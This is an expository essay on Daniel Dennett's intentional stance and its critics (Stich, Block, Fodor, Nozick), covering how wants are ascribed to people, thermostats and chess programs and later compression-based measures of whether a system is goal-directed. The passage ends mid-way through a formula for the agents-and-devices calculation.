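# Dennett's intentional stance and the question of what an agent wants

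## Dennett's three stances and how wants are ascribed

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set it out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and restated it in *True Believers* (1981), which he came to regard as the main statement of his position. People routinely take this stance towards one another without noticing. They also take it towards dogs, chess programs and sometimes heating systems, as when they say that the heating "thinks" the room is cold. Dennett described the habit as a method with rules and drawbacks, and compared it with other methods of predicting the same things.

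"Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose". This sense goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held, roughly, that mental states such as beliefs and wishes differ from physical things because they are about something. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can reliably and usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. To ascribe a want to a thing is to say that it has that want, which may or may not be true. A want, or goal, is an outcome that somebody describes a thing as acting to bring about.

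### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's example in 1971 is a person who plays chess against a computer and tries to work out its next move.

If the player has a copy of the program, he can follow its instructions by hand to find the reply to any move he might make. This is the design stance, in which he predicts what the machine will do from how it was designed and assumes that it works as designed. He needs to know what each part is for, but not what it is made of. He can choose the level of detail, dividing the machine into routines that generate strategies and test consequences, into multipliers and dividers, or into transistors and switches. In the same way, almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But such predictions hold only while nothing breaks, and he cannot tell from the design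 alone when something will.

A player taking the physical stance would start from the machine's physical state and apply the laws of physics, tracing the electrical input through every component to the printed output. This would work in principle, even for breakdowns, but the number of variables makes it hopeless in practice, and Dennett calls the attempt pointless and herculean. People mostly use the physical stance for simple failures, as when they predict that the computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

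By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player could only hope to predict a program's move by taking the intentional stance, which means working out the best move and expecting the machine to make it. He assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough to find the best move. He can do this without seeing the program or a wiring diagram, but he needs to know the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with its weight), its constraints (the rules and the position on the board) and its information, including any misinformation. If that information includes the player's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, the machine's best move may exploit that weakness.

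Dennett acknowledges that predictions made from the intentional stance are precarious. A player trying to predict a chess computer's move may be wrong about the computer's goals or information. The position may offer several equally good moves, or the player may be worse at chess than the computer and miss the move it will make. The prediction can also fail if the program has a flaw, since the player has assumed it has none. Still, of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them, so the intentional stance narrows the options even when it cannot pick out a single move. Dennett gives a similar example outside chess in the 1981 paper, where he remarks that nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but one can be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today.

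The choice between stances is practical, and one person can switch between them without contradiction. A person takes the intentional stance when playing chess against a computer, the design stance when trying to improve it, and the physical stance when repairing it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for people who work on AI safety, applies the stances to a housekeeping robot. The physical stance concerns the robot's gears, the design stance its processor and memory or its user interface, and the intentional stance its beliefs and wants. In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the chess computer really has beliefs and desires, arguing that a player who speaks of "goal-specifications" instead will make exactly the same predictions. He and his critics later debated the question for decades.

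### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

*True Believers* gives the procedure. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. Given its place in the world and its purpose, he works out what beliefs it ought to have, then what desires it ought to have. Finally, he reasons from those beliefs and desires to what the agent ought to do, and predicts that it will do so. This often, though not always, yields a definite answer. "Ought" here refers to what a well-designed agent in that position would believe and want, not to a moral obligation.

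Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to ascribe to an agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Exposure to a fact is normally enough to ascribe belief in it. If a man with good eyesight was awake and standing by while somebody loaded a gun, nobody would accept that he didn't know it was loaded unless there was a remarkable explanation. The agent's interests limit which of the available truths to ascribe. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a group discussing AI in a pub where a television is showing football. Those who care only about AI will form beliefs about the conversation and few about the match. The rule ascribes slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things, and it leaves out false ones. Dennett answers that ascribing a false belief requires an account of how it arose, and that this account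 will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he believes, truly, that Jones told him so and that Jones is no fool.

Dennett traces human desires to a short list of basic ones: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. He calls them basic because naming any of them normally ends the question "Why?". Other desires derive from these, because people want what they believe is good for them and what they believe is the best means to other things they want. A woman who runs for a bus wants to catch it to get to work, and wants to get to work to be paid. After a few more steps, the explanation ends with food and comfort. A strange or self-destructive desire, like a false belief, needs a special explanation.

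No observer could ascribe to someone the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless he said that he wanted them. But because he has to say something in order to be served, he may commit himself to a more exact desire than the one he had before he spoke. Dennett gives the example of a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many he wants.

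When a creature cannot speak and shares nothing with us, the predictor has to rely on the creature's needs. In the 1971 paper, Dennett imagines travellers who land on a planet full of unfamiliar moving things. If the travellers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work there, they can find out what helps and harms these creatures, estimate which goals would serve their survival and propagation, and use those goals to predict their behaviour. He concedes that the method is circular, since the travellers infer beliefs from behaviour by assuming certain desires, and infer desires from behaviour by assuming certain beliefs. The only constraints on these inferences are the creatures' evident needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that selection has designed them well.

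The assumption of good design, or rationality, requires an agent to believe what follows from its other beliefs, at least where this matters for the action in question. Dennett's example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right. The prediction that the mouse will go right assumes that it puts together "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left". If a mouse could hold both beliefs and still fail to draw the conclusion, ascribing them would not help predict where it would run. Dennett does not suppose that mice contemplate logic. The predictor may credit the mouse with either a rule of inference or a belief that does the same job, and the prediction is the same.

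No real agent is perfectly rational, so the predictor starts from the ideal and revises downward. When someone does something unexpected, people usually first question his information (perhaps he did not hear, or does not know English) or how he weighs his goals, and only then his rationality. Each allowance for irrationality makes prediction more cumbersome, and a predictor who makes enough of them ends up back at the design stance.

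*True Believers* illustrates the whole procedure with a telephone call. A bystander in Mrs Gardner's kitchen hears her side of the call and learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The bystander treats the caller as rational and works out what he ought to believe and want. He ought to believe that his boss is coming to dinner, that there is too little wine in the house, that shops sell wine, and that the car will get him to a shop and home. He ought to want to have a pleasant evening, keep his boss's good opinion and get home safely. Knowing nothing about the route, the traffic or the caller's muscles, the bystander predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett considers the prediction a bit risky but a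 good bet.

The inference from an act back to a want is much less secure, because the same act can point to different wants depending on what the agent is assumed to believe. Suppose a second onlooker, who heard nothing of the call, sees the caller come out of the wine shop with a bottle. If the onlooker assumes the man believes he has a guest to entertain, the purchase shows that the man wants to be a good host. If the onlooker assumes the man believes the dinner is off, it shows that he wants a drink. If the onlooker assumes the man believes his boss is a recovering alcoholic, it suggests malice.

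Dennett gives the example of a man standing under a tree. His standing there indicates a belief that it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and it indicates a want to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him doesn't settle the matter, because his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth, and that want would need evidence in turn, without end. Dennett replies that the ascriptions can be circular in a particular case without being circular in general, because people generally believe and want what they ought to, given their circumstances. Ascribing beliefs and wants therefore depends heavily on a presumption of rationality that observation cannot replace, and an onlooker who drops it has no obvious place to start.

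### The thermostat and the lectern

If prediction is the test for ascribing wants, we need to know how simple a thing can be and still pass. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats, partly to provoke. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

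Other writers attribute more to the thermostat. In the version of the stance that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the thermostat thinks that closing the switch is the way to raise the temperature. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, some of them about the boiler. For ordinary purposes the difference doesn't matter, since all these versions predict the same switching. McCarthy sees a reason to prefer a richer version only when the thermometer might be faulty, because one then needs to distinguish the thermostat's belief about the temperature from the actual temperature.

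McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs and a goal to a thermostat in order to study it, since its workings are easy to understand without them. He still considers the ascription legitimate, and it has a modest use. Thermostats measure temperature by various mechanisms, but the beliefs and the goal are the same across models. Someone who has never looked inside a thermostat can therefore predict that opening a window in January will make the heating come on.

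Dennett used the lectern he was lecturing from as an example. It can be described as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. If that is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one and the term is useless.

Dennett rules the lectern out because describing it as having beliefs and desires gives the audience no predictive power they lacked before. Everyone already knew it would do nothing, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire afterwards to fit. If somebody cools the room, the thermostat's supposed goal lets an observer correctly predict a particular change. If somebody carries the lectern into the corridor, it stays there, and the interpreter has to change its supposed belief about where the centre of civilisation is.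 McCarthy reaches a similar verdict through a rule of economy, which prefers the ascription with fewer beliefs when two account equally well for what a thing does. Under this rule, a stone that never changes or behaves is ascribed no beliefs.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because an engineer who fully understands the thermostat gains nothing by ascribing wants to it either. Dennett knew of this objection and replied that anyone may choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter. The argument over whether ascribed wants are real begins with this reply.

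### Black box, policy and utility function

Later writers often put these questions in the vocabulary of computer science and economics, and three of its terms are indispensable.

A black box is a system that an observer considers only through its inputs and outputs. A chess player who has no access to a computer's program treats the computer as a black box, with his moves as the inputs and its moves as the outputs. Whether a system is a black box depends on the observer's access, so the same computer need not be one to its programmer. Dennett applies the term to social science methods for inferring what people believe from their behaviour, history and culture, without looking into the brain. McCarthy similarly distinguishes behavioural definitions of a mental quality, which refer to what a system does or would do, from structural definitions, which refer to its internal state.

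A policy is a rule that gives a system's action in every situation it could meet, including those that never arise. McCarthy's thermostat has a one-sentence policy, which is to turn the heat on if the room is a degree too cold, turn it off if the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise change nothing. The lectern's policy is even shorter. A chess computer's policy assigns a move to every position in which it could have to play. Nobody could write out the whole list, but the program can generate any entry on demand. An outside observer sees only the entries that come up. If two different programs have the same policy, an observer can't distinguish them by their moves, however many games they play.

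A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In machine learning it is usually called a reward function. Dennett doesn't rely on the term in either paper, but his chess computer's weighted goals are close to a utility function, and he observes that game theory and economics also predict people's behavior by presuming that they are rational. Under the standard model, we expect the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives it.

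How strong a want to stay dry an onlooker ascribes to the man under the tree depends on what the onlooker assumes he believes. Suppose he can walk home at once, wet but on time, which is worth 4 to him, or wait under the tree. If he waits and the tree keeps the rain off, he ends up dry but late, which has an unknown utility *u*. If the tree leaks, he ends up wet and late, which is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability he gives to the tree keeping him dry. Waiting then has an expected utility of *p* × *u*, and he waits if this is more than 4. An onlooker who sees him wait and assumes he trusts the tree completely (*p* = 1) can conclude that *u* is above 4. An onlooker who assumes he gives the tree an even chance (*p* = ½) has to conclude that *u* is above 8, and so ascribes to him a stronger want to stay dry from the same act.

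## What makes an ascribed want true

In *True Believers*, Dennett claims that all there is to being a true believer is being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. Such a system holds a particular belief if the belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of it. Dennett states the claim for belief, but he ascribes desires by the same procedure, so it covers wants too. Once an onlooker has settled how strongly the man under the tree wants to stay dry, and predicts well from the answer, there is in his view no further question of whether the man really has that want. Similarly, "The chess program wants to win the knight" is true if the interpretation that best predicts the program's moves includes that want.

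Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can discern it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance works. His position draws on both of the views that philosophers had tended to see as the only options. On one, whether someone has a belief is an internal matter of fact, like whether he has caught a virus, and observers can often guess it from outside. On the other, it is like whether someone has style or talent, and the answer depends on what the person asking is interested in.

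### The charge of instrumentalism

An instrumentalist about a theory values it for its predictions and does not suppose that its terms name real things. Many philosophers read Dennett as an instrumentalist about beliefs and wants. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, written some thirty years earlier) collects the passages that invite this reading. Dennett had called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting and explaining action. He had also classed them as what Hans Reichenbach called abstracta, logical constructs that help with a calculation, rather than illata, which a theory posits as existing things.

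One of his examples involves two robots built to match a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's as closely as you like. Sally runs a different program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, though her delays and errors may differ from Mary's. An observer who ascribes Mary's wants to all three will predict their actions equally well, so from the intentional stance Ruth and Sally want whatever Mary wants.

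Dennett left open what goes on inside an agent that wants something, so that responsibility would not depend on the results of brain science. He thought that nobody could be a responsible agent without really having beliefs and wants. Suppose that wanting ice cream were the same thing as having a certain type of brain state or running a certain program. Scientists might then find that the people who apparently want ice cream have no such state or program in common, which would mean that none of them wants it. As Stich points out, no such discovery could threaten a claim that is only about predictability.

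In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends his earlier comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody will find by taking an object apart, yet physicists rely on it. Peter Smith had attacked the comparison because he thought centres of gravity were useful simplifications, and Fred Dretske because he thought they were real. Dennett contrasts the centre of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that could enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. If we call only the centre of gravity real, the reason is that it helps us represent real forces. Dennett thinks beliefs and wants count as real in the same way, and he calls this position mild realism.

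### What the Martians miss

If wants count as real because they help with prediction, a good enough predictor might have no use for them. Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett, imagining Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They track the subatomic particles on Wall Street and work out, days ahead, which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, without ever needing to suppose that a broker wants anything. Whether someone has wants then seems to depend on who is predicting their behavior.

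Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the dial and vibrations of his vocal cords. The market would have done the same thing next if he had placed the order in any of countless other ways, or if any of countless other people had placed it. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern. Dennett compares him to someone who has studied one spark plug and doesn't realise that many different devices would fit the same socket and run the engine just as well.

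Dennett then imagines a Martian competing with the bystander in Mrs Gardner's kitchen to predict what will happen. Both predict the car, the two people and the bottle. The Martian has to calculate everything on the way, including how the car avoids a collision by slowing at a junction five miles off. The bystander knew nothing about the junction, so his success looks like magic to the Martian. A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also use physics to foresee the bystander's prediction. Dennett accepted this, but replied that the Martian would still have no idea how a lump of matter so cut off from the events had produced a true sentence about them.

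Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. A Martian who competes with someone already treats his opponent as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett uses this flaw to argue that beings who observe, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance towards themselves. The Martians must therefore have the idea of a want, even if they might not apply it to us.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* takes the Martians to show that whether a system has intentions depends partly on how well the observer can model it. It advises people who work on AI to ask how much sense it makes, given what they know, to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it "is" one. Dennett draws nearly the opposite lesson. The Martians don't need the stance, but it would work if they used it, and that fact doesn't depend on them. On his view, "this system wants X" is, in ordinary cases, true or false.

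### When a pattern is real

This answer relies on the word "pattern", which Dennett defined only in 1991. He printed six small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots, all made by the same program. The program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to form five black bars, and added noise by changing some of the dots at random. One picture is almost clean. Two others have 25 per cent noise, and the bars still show. The last has so much noise that nobody could tell it from random dots.

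Suppose someone has to send one of these pictures to a person who can't see it. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. He can send the nearly clean picture in fewer bits by giving the rule and then the exceptions. If nine dots are wrong and he uses ten bits to number each of them, the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule adds a few more. For the last picture, this method saves nothing. Dennett follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than a list of its items. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Later researchers turned this idea into numerical measures of how much talk of goals shortens the description of a system.

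The noisy pictures compress less than Dennett's account suggests. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, numbering all 225 of them takes 2,250 bits, far more than the plain list. A better code for the exceptions makes the description shorter than the list, but with randomly scattered noise even the best possible code needs about 730 bits. That saves only about a fifth of the list's length, even though anyone can see the bars at a glance.

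But people often don't need an exact copy. A sender may report only that the picture shows bars with 25 per cent noise, or just that it shows bars. Ascriptions of wants are loose descriptions of this kind, which allow some errors so that they can be short. Dennett's test for them is whether one could make money by betting on them. Someone who uses the rule for the bars to bet on the next dot, and allows for the noise when he accepts odds, will get rich. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, and people have got rich by selling those patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

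Dennett uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway, to get from dots to wants. The game runs in steps on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. In every other case it is off. Because this rule is the whole physics of the world and every cell is visible, anyone who applies it can predict what comes next with perfect accuracy.

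Some groups of cells hold together as they change. A glider is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, changing shape as it goes. An eater destroys a glider that runs into it, then repairs itself. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict a good deal without computing each cell, though the predictions can fail because stray debris can break either of them. In principle, one could use such parts to build a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation, including running a chess program. With the apparatus to copy itself, the machine would need about ten trillion cells, and if each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

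An observer of that screen could predict what comes next by applying the rule to trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. He could also work out White's best move and predict that the stream of gliders representing it will appear next. The second method might fail, since the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine in mid-game, but it takes vastly less calculation. Dennett thinks people avoid just as much calculation every day. We can easily predict that a man will duck if somebody throws a brick at him, though it would be hopeless to try to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from nerve to nerve.

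On Dennett's view, then, "this configuration wants checkmate" can be true in a world that everybody knows contains only cells turning on and off. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a want must be either an extra ingredient or a fiction. But it does not show by itself that the pattern is one of wanting, since the bars in the dot pictures also pass the test for a real pattern and have no wants. To show that, Dennett still needs his claim that predictability from the intentional stance is all there is to having wants, which is the claim his critics attack.

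### Stich on irrational people

The stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but people often aren't rational. Stich describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. Someone who insists that the boy is rational has to conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. A simpler explanation is that he is not yet good at sums.

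Stich's examples of irrational wants are just as ordinary. Smith is badly allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys the bar at the checkout and gobbles it. Brown collects spiders, which have no value and which he does not find very pretty. He dislikes hot weather, yet he spends his holiday in Nevada looking for a desert species he doesn't have. It is hard to argue that either man *ought* to want these things. So if we ascribe to people only the wants they ought to have, we cannot say that Smith wants the chocolate or that Brown wants the spider.

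Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, the ideal of rationality stays, and where a person falls short of it, no coherent description in terms of beliefs and wants is available. Stich thinks this is plainly false of familiar failings, since we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. Dennett also can't rely on evolution to show that real people meet the ideal, because natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats every similar food as poison will have many false beliefs, but may well live longer because of them.

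The soft line starts from the ideal and adjusts for the failings that observation reveals, such as a poor memory or weak reasoning. Dennett was wary of it at first. He compared allowing some level of error to changing the rules of chess so that a game with a limited number of illegal moves would count as legal. Later he granted that people learn a great deal about one another's quirks from experience, but he insisted that this knowledge builds on a basic assumption of rationality.

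*Real Patterns* makes the soft line look better. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the same noisy data. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. The other finds some order in what the first treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Both make money. In the same way, "the boy wants to give the right change" can be true even though he gets it wrong, and adding that he is bad at sums makes the description longer and more accurate. Smith's chocolate is a harder case, because the rule for ascribing wants picks out the wrong want, and an observer has to learn the right one by watching Smith. Dennett allows for odd wants as long as there is a special story behind each, but collecting spiders is not much odder than most hobbies.

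Stich would drop the ideal. He doubts that anyone knows what it means to say what a creature ought to believe or want. He asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there, and whether it should want as many offspring as possible. In his view, we measure other people against ourselves. When we say that someone believes something, we mean that he is in an inner state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it sincerely. We all make slips in arithmetic, so we can easily say what the boy believes, but we struggle to describe someone whose reasoning is quite unlike ours. If we extend this to wants, "this system wants X" means that the system is in a state sufficiently like ours when we want X. That would be hard to judge for anything that doesn't think much as we do.

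### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine whose behaviour is faultless. Block used it to attack a view inspired by Turing's test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. The example also threatens Dennett's account of wants.

Block considers every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of words. Given enough time, a large team picks out all the conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each turn, and records them on tape for a machine. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.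 After the questioner replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can go on like this for an hour on any subject. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

He argues that the trick would work for more than typing. If a robot's senses could deliver only a finite number of different signals in a given time, as a camera does when it records black and white dots, programmers could in principle list every sequence of signals and store a response to each. The robot would then act as intelligently as a person in every situation, but only by looking up stored responses.

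An observer would predict the conversational machine best by treating it as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and wants. It therefore has those opinions and wants by the criterion in *True Believers*. Most people will feel, as Block does, that a device that searches a tape has no wants.

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) makes two replies. The first is that such machines are only logically possible. Even if a questioner had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each of thirty turns, the programmers would have to provide for 10⁹⁰ different conversations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett compares the case to an object that attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment of a magnet. He says physicists would have much more important things to worry about than whether to call it a magnet, because their whole picture depends on attraction and alignment going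 together. He also says that only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass Turing's test in our world. This may well be right, but it only makes Dennett's criterion a reliable sign of a mind in our world, while Block was asking what having a mind consists in.

Dennett's second reply is that looking up an answer may be the last step of intelligent work done earlier. A navigator can look up his position in a book of tables, where the hard trigonometry is already done, without being mindless. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake at night composing replies to remarks nobody had yet made, the replies would still have been his witticisms. So anyone who discovers a giant table behind a conversation should infer that an intelligent agent was at work, though inspecting the machine may not reveal who it was. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a separate reply to Block, rejects his argument on the ground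 that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters here, rather than the nature of its internal processes.

Block can accept much of Dennett's second reply, since he credits the programmers too. He compares his machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible remarks without being their author. But the reply creates a problem for Dennett, because if the intelligence behind the remarks belongs to the people who stored them, an observer could predict the machine very well by ascribing wants to it and still be wrong about who has the wants. To find out, he would have to learn how the machine came to produce its replies, which he could not learn from successful predictions, however many he made.

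### Fodor and the states inside the head

Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs and wants are states of the brain that cause behaviour, and that they take the form of sentences in a "language of thought". Dennett calls this industrial-strength Realism. As he presents it, everyday talk of wants works because it dimly picks up the pattern of these inner sentences through the noise, just as bars that a program first drew cleanly remain visible after some of the dots are spoiled. For Fodor, "this system wants X" is true only if the system contains such an inner sentence.

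Dennett replies that an orderly result does not need an orderly original. He made a second set of pictures in which black dots clustered around five centres and thinned out gradually. A program picked narrow vertical slits at random, each three dots high, and gave all the dots in a slit the colour of the majority. After many rounds, sharp edges appeared and the bars looked much like the first set, although nobody had laid down any bars. Natural selection can produce order similarly. Birds' wings follow principles of aerodynamics that are not written down anywhere in the bird. Dennett also thinks that words make wants look more definite than they are, as when the customer has to say how many beans he would like.

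In *True Believers*, Dennett separates two empirical claims. The first, which he considers confirmed beyond doubt, is that the intentional stance describes a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape in the brain produces it. He thought in 1981 that some loose version of the second claim would prove correct, because the brain copes with an almost limitless variety of situations without growing impossibly large, and language is the only known system of representation that could explain how. He objects to people who think the second claim follows from the first, but he does not claim that Fodor is wrong about the brain.

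Dennett also thinks internal organisation matters, as his thermostat example shows. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as easily regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the mechanism makes its "want" about temperature. Dennett imagines engineers giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes its internal organisation more complex and the device harder to transfer to any other job. Eventually it is reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and about this particular room. Dennett takes this to show that only something with a rich internal organisation could be predictable in as many ways as a person is. In *Get Real* he agrees with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust or jello could not sustain beliefs.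 But he would first establish that the stance works, and only then interpret some of the inner states as representations, because of the part they play in the behaviour.

Dennett holds that a want can be a pattern and still cause things. He imagines a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window, first in New York and then in Tokyo. To predict the size of the crowd, one needs to know what passers-by will believe when they read the sign, which matters far more than the colour of the lettering. If changing the belief changes the size of the crowd, that is ordinary experimental evidence that the belief is a cause. Fodor means a different kind of cause, a particular state in a particular head.

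Asking for more risks making "this system wants X" false of everyone. Stich also takes beliefs and desires to be inner states that help cause behaviour, and he accepts that if the brain lacks the organisation this requires, beliefs and desires don't exist. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than talk of beliefs that people will stop talking that way, at least in science. Dennett doubts that this will happen, because a description that predicts more but takes far more work to use may not be worth having.

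Stich has another argument for inner causes, which uses a concession of Dennett's. Dennett had granted that some discoveries would upset our view of a person as a believer and a moral agent, such as the discovery that some "people" are organic puppets that Martians control remotely. Stich asks why this should matter if predictability is all that counts, since the puppets are as predictable as before. Dennett could answer as he did about the lookup table, that there are real wants behind the behaviour but they belong to the Martians. In that case, "this system wants X" is true only if the process that makes the prediction succeed belongs to that system, so predictive success alone is not quite enough.

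## Measuring whether a system is better described by goals

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, tests goals much as Dennett tests patterns, by whether they shorten a description. If one person tells another what a mind wants and how good it is at getting it, the second person may need fewer bits to record what happens. The intentional stance is worth taking if this saves more bits than it takes to describe the mind. Otherwise, describing the system as a mind does not improve predictions.

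Yudkowsky also measures how good a mind is at getting what it wants, which he calls its optimisation power, in bits. He ranks all the possible outcomes by the mind's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one. An outcome in the top thousandth scores about 10 bits, and one in the top millionth about 20. The score corresponds to how surprised an observer would be to see such a good outcome if nothing had been steering towards it.

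A commenter on the post pointed out that an observer needs to know how probable the outcome would be if a mind were at work, as well as how surprising it would be by chance. Suppose the observer knows that any mind would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that there is no mind, even though chance would produce one as good only once in 1,024 attempts. The message-length test avoids the mistake of judging by surprise alone because it compares two complete descriptions of what happened.

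The test also stops an observer from inventing a goal to fit any event. Suppose somebody flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails. An observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly that jumble, but specifying the jumble takes 30 bits, so this explanation is no shorter than a plain list of the flips.

Yudkowsky adds a second condition, that no better description of the system makes talk of optimisation unnecessary. For example, we can describe a coin that always comes up heads without saying that it wants to. He thinks goals give the better description when people can't predict a system's steps in detail but can predict a narrow range of final outcomes. He accepts that this depends on the observer, since a mind as powerful as Nozick's Martians might never need to mention wants.

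### A mouse in a two-way maze

Suppose an experimenter puts a mouse in a maze with two arms and tosses a coin before each trial to decide which arm will hold the cheese. In 20 trials the mouse reaches the cheese 18 times. Two observers who know where the cheese was in each trial want to record the mouse's turns as briefly as possible. The best code for an event of probability *p* uses log₂(1/*p*) bits, so better predictions allow a shorter record.

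The first observer thinks the mouse turns at random, so he gives every turn a probability of ½, and his record takes 20 bits. The second thinks the mouse wants the cheese and takes the turn that leads to it nine times in ten. Each turn that leads to the cheese adds only 0.15 bits to her record, and each wrong turn adds 3.32, for a total of about 9.4 bits. Her record is about 10.6 bits shorter than his because she assumed a goal.

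She also has to state her hypothesis. If the mouse might equally well have wanted any of 16 things, specifying the cheese takes 4 bits, and choosing the mouse's success rate from ten options takes another 3.3. After subtracting these, she still saves about 3.3 bits compared with assuming that the mouse turns at random. If there were 1,000 things it might have wanted, stating the hypothesis would take about 13.3 bits, which is more than her predictions save, so assuming random turns would take fewer bits. Another 20 trials with the same success rate would double the saving from her predictions, and her hypothesis would again take fewer bits overall.

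Suppose a third observer says that the mouse turns towards the smell of cheese nine times in ten. He gives each turn the same probability as the second observer did, so he also saves 10.6 bits, and more trials in this maze can't distinguish the two hypotheses. The rule about the smell is about as short as the statement that the mouse wants the cheese. By Yudkowsky's second condition, somebody who has the rule doesn't need to say that the mouse wants the cheese, unless wanting it also explains other things the mouse does.

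### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It calls a system a device if we describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimises. The same system can be both. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a neural network that plays well even without looking ahead. Described as a device, this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it is easy to say that it wants to win at Go.

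An observer who makes the calculation starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals, and gives each item a weight. For every device, he works out how probable it made the observed behaviour, and he takes the weighted average, *D*. For every goal, he finds the best actions in the given environment and supposes that an agent takes one of them except for some fraction of errors. He averages over all the possible error rates and all the goals to get *A*. If he thought at the start that an agent and a device were equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

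P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

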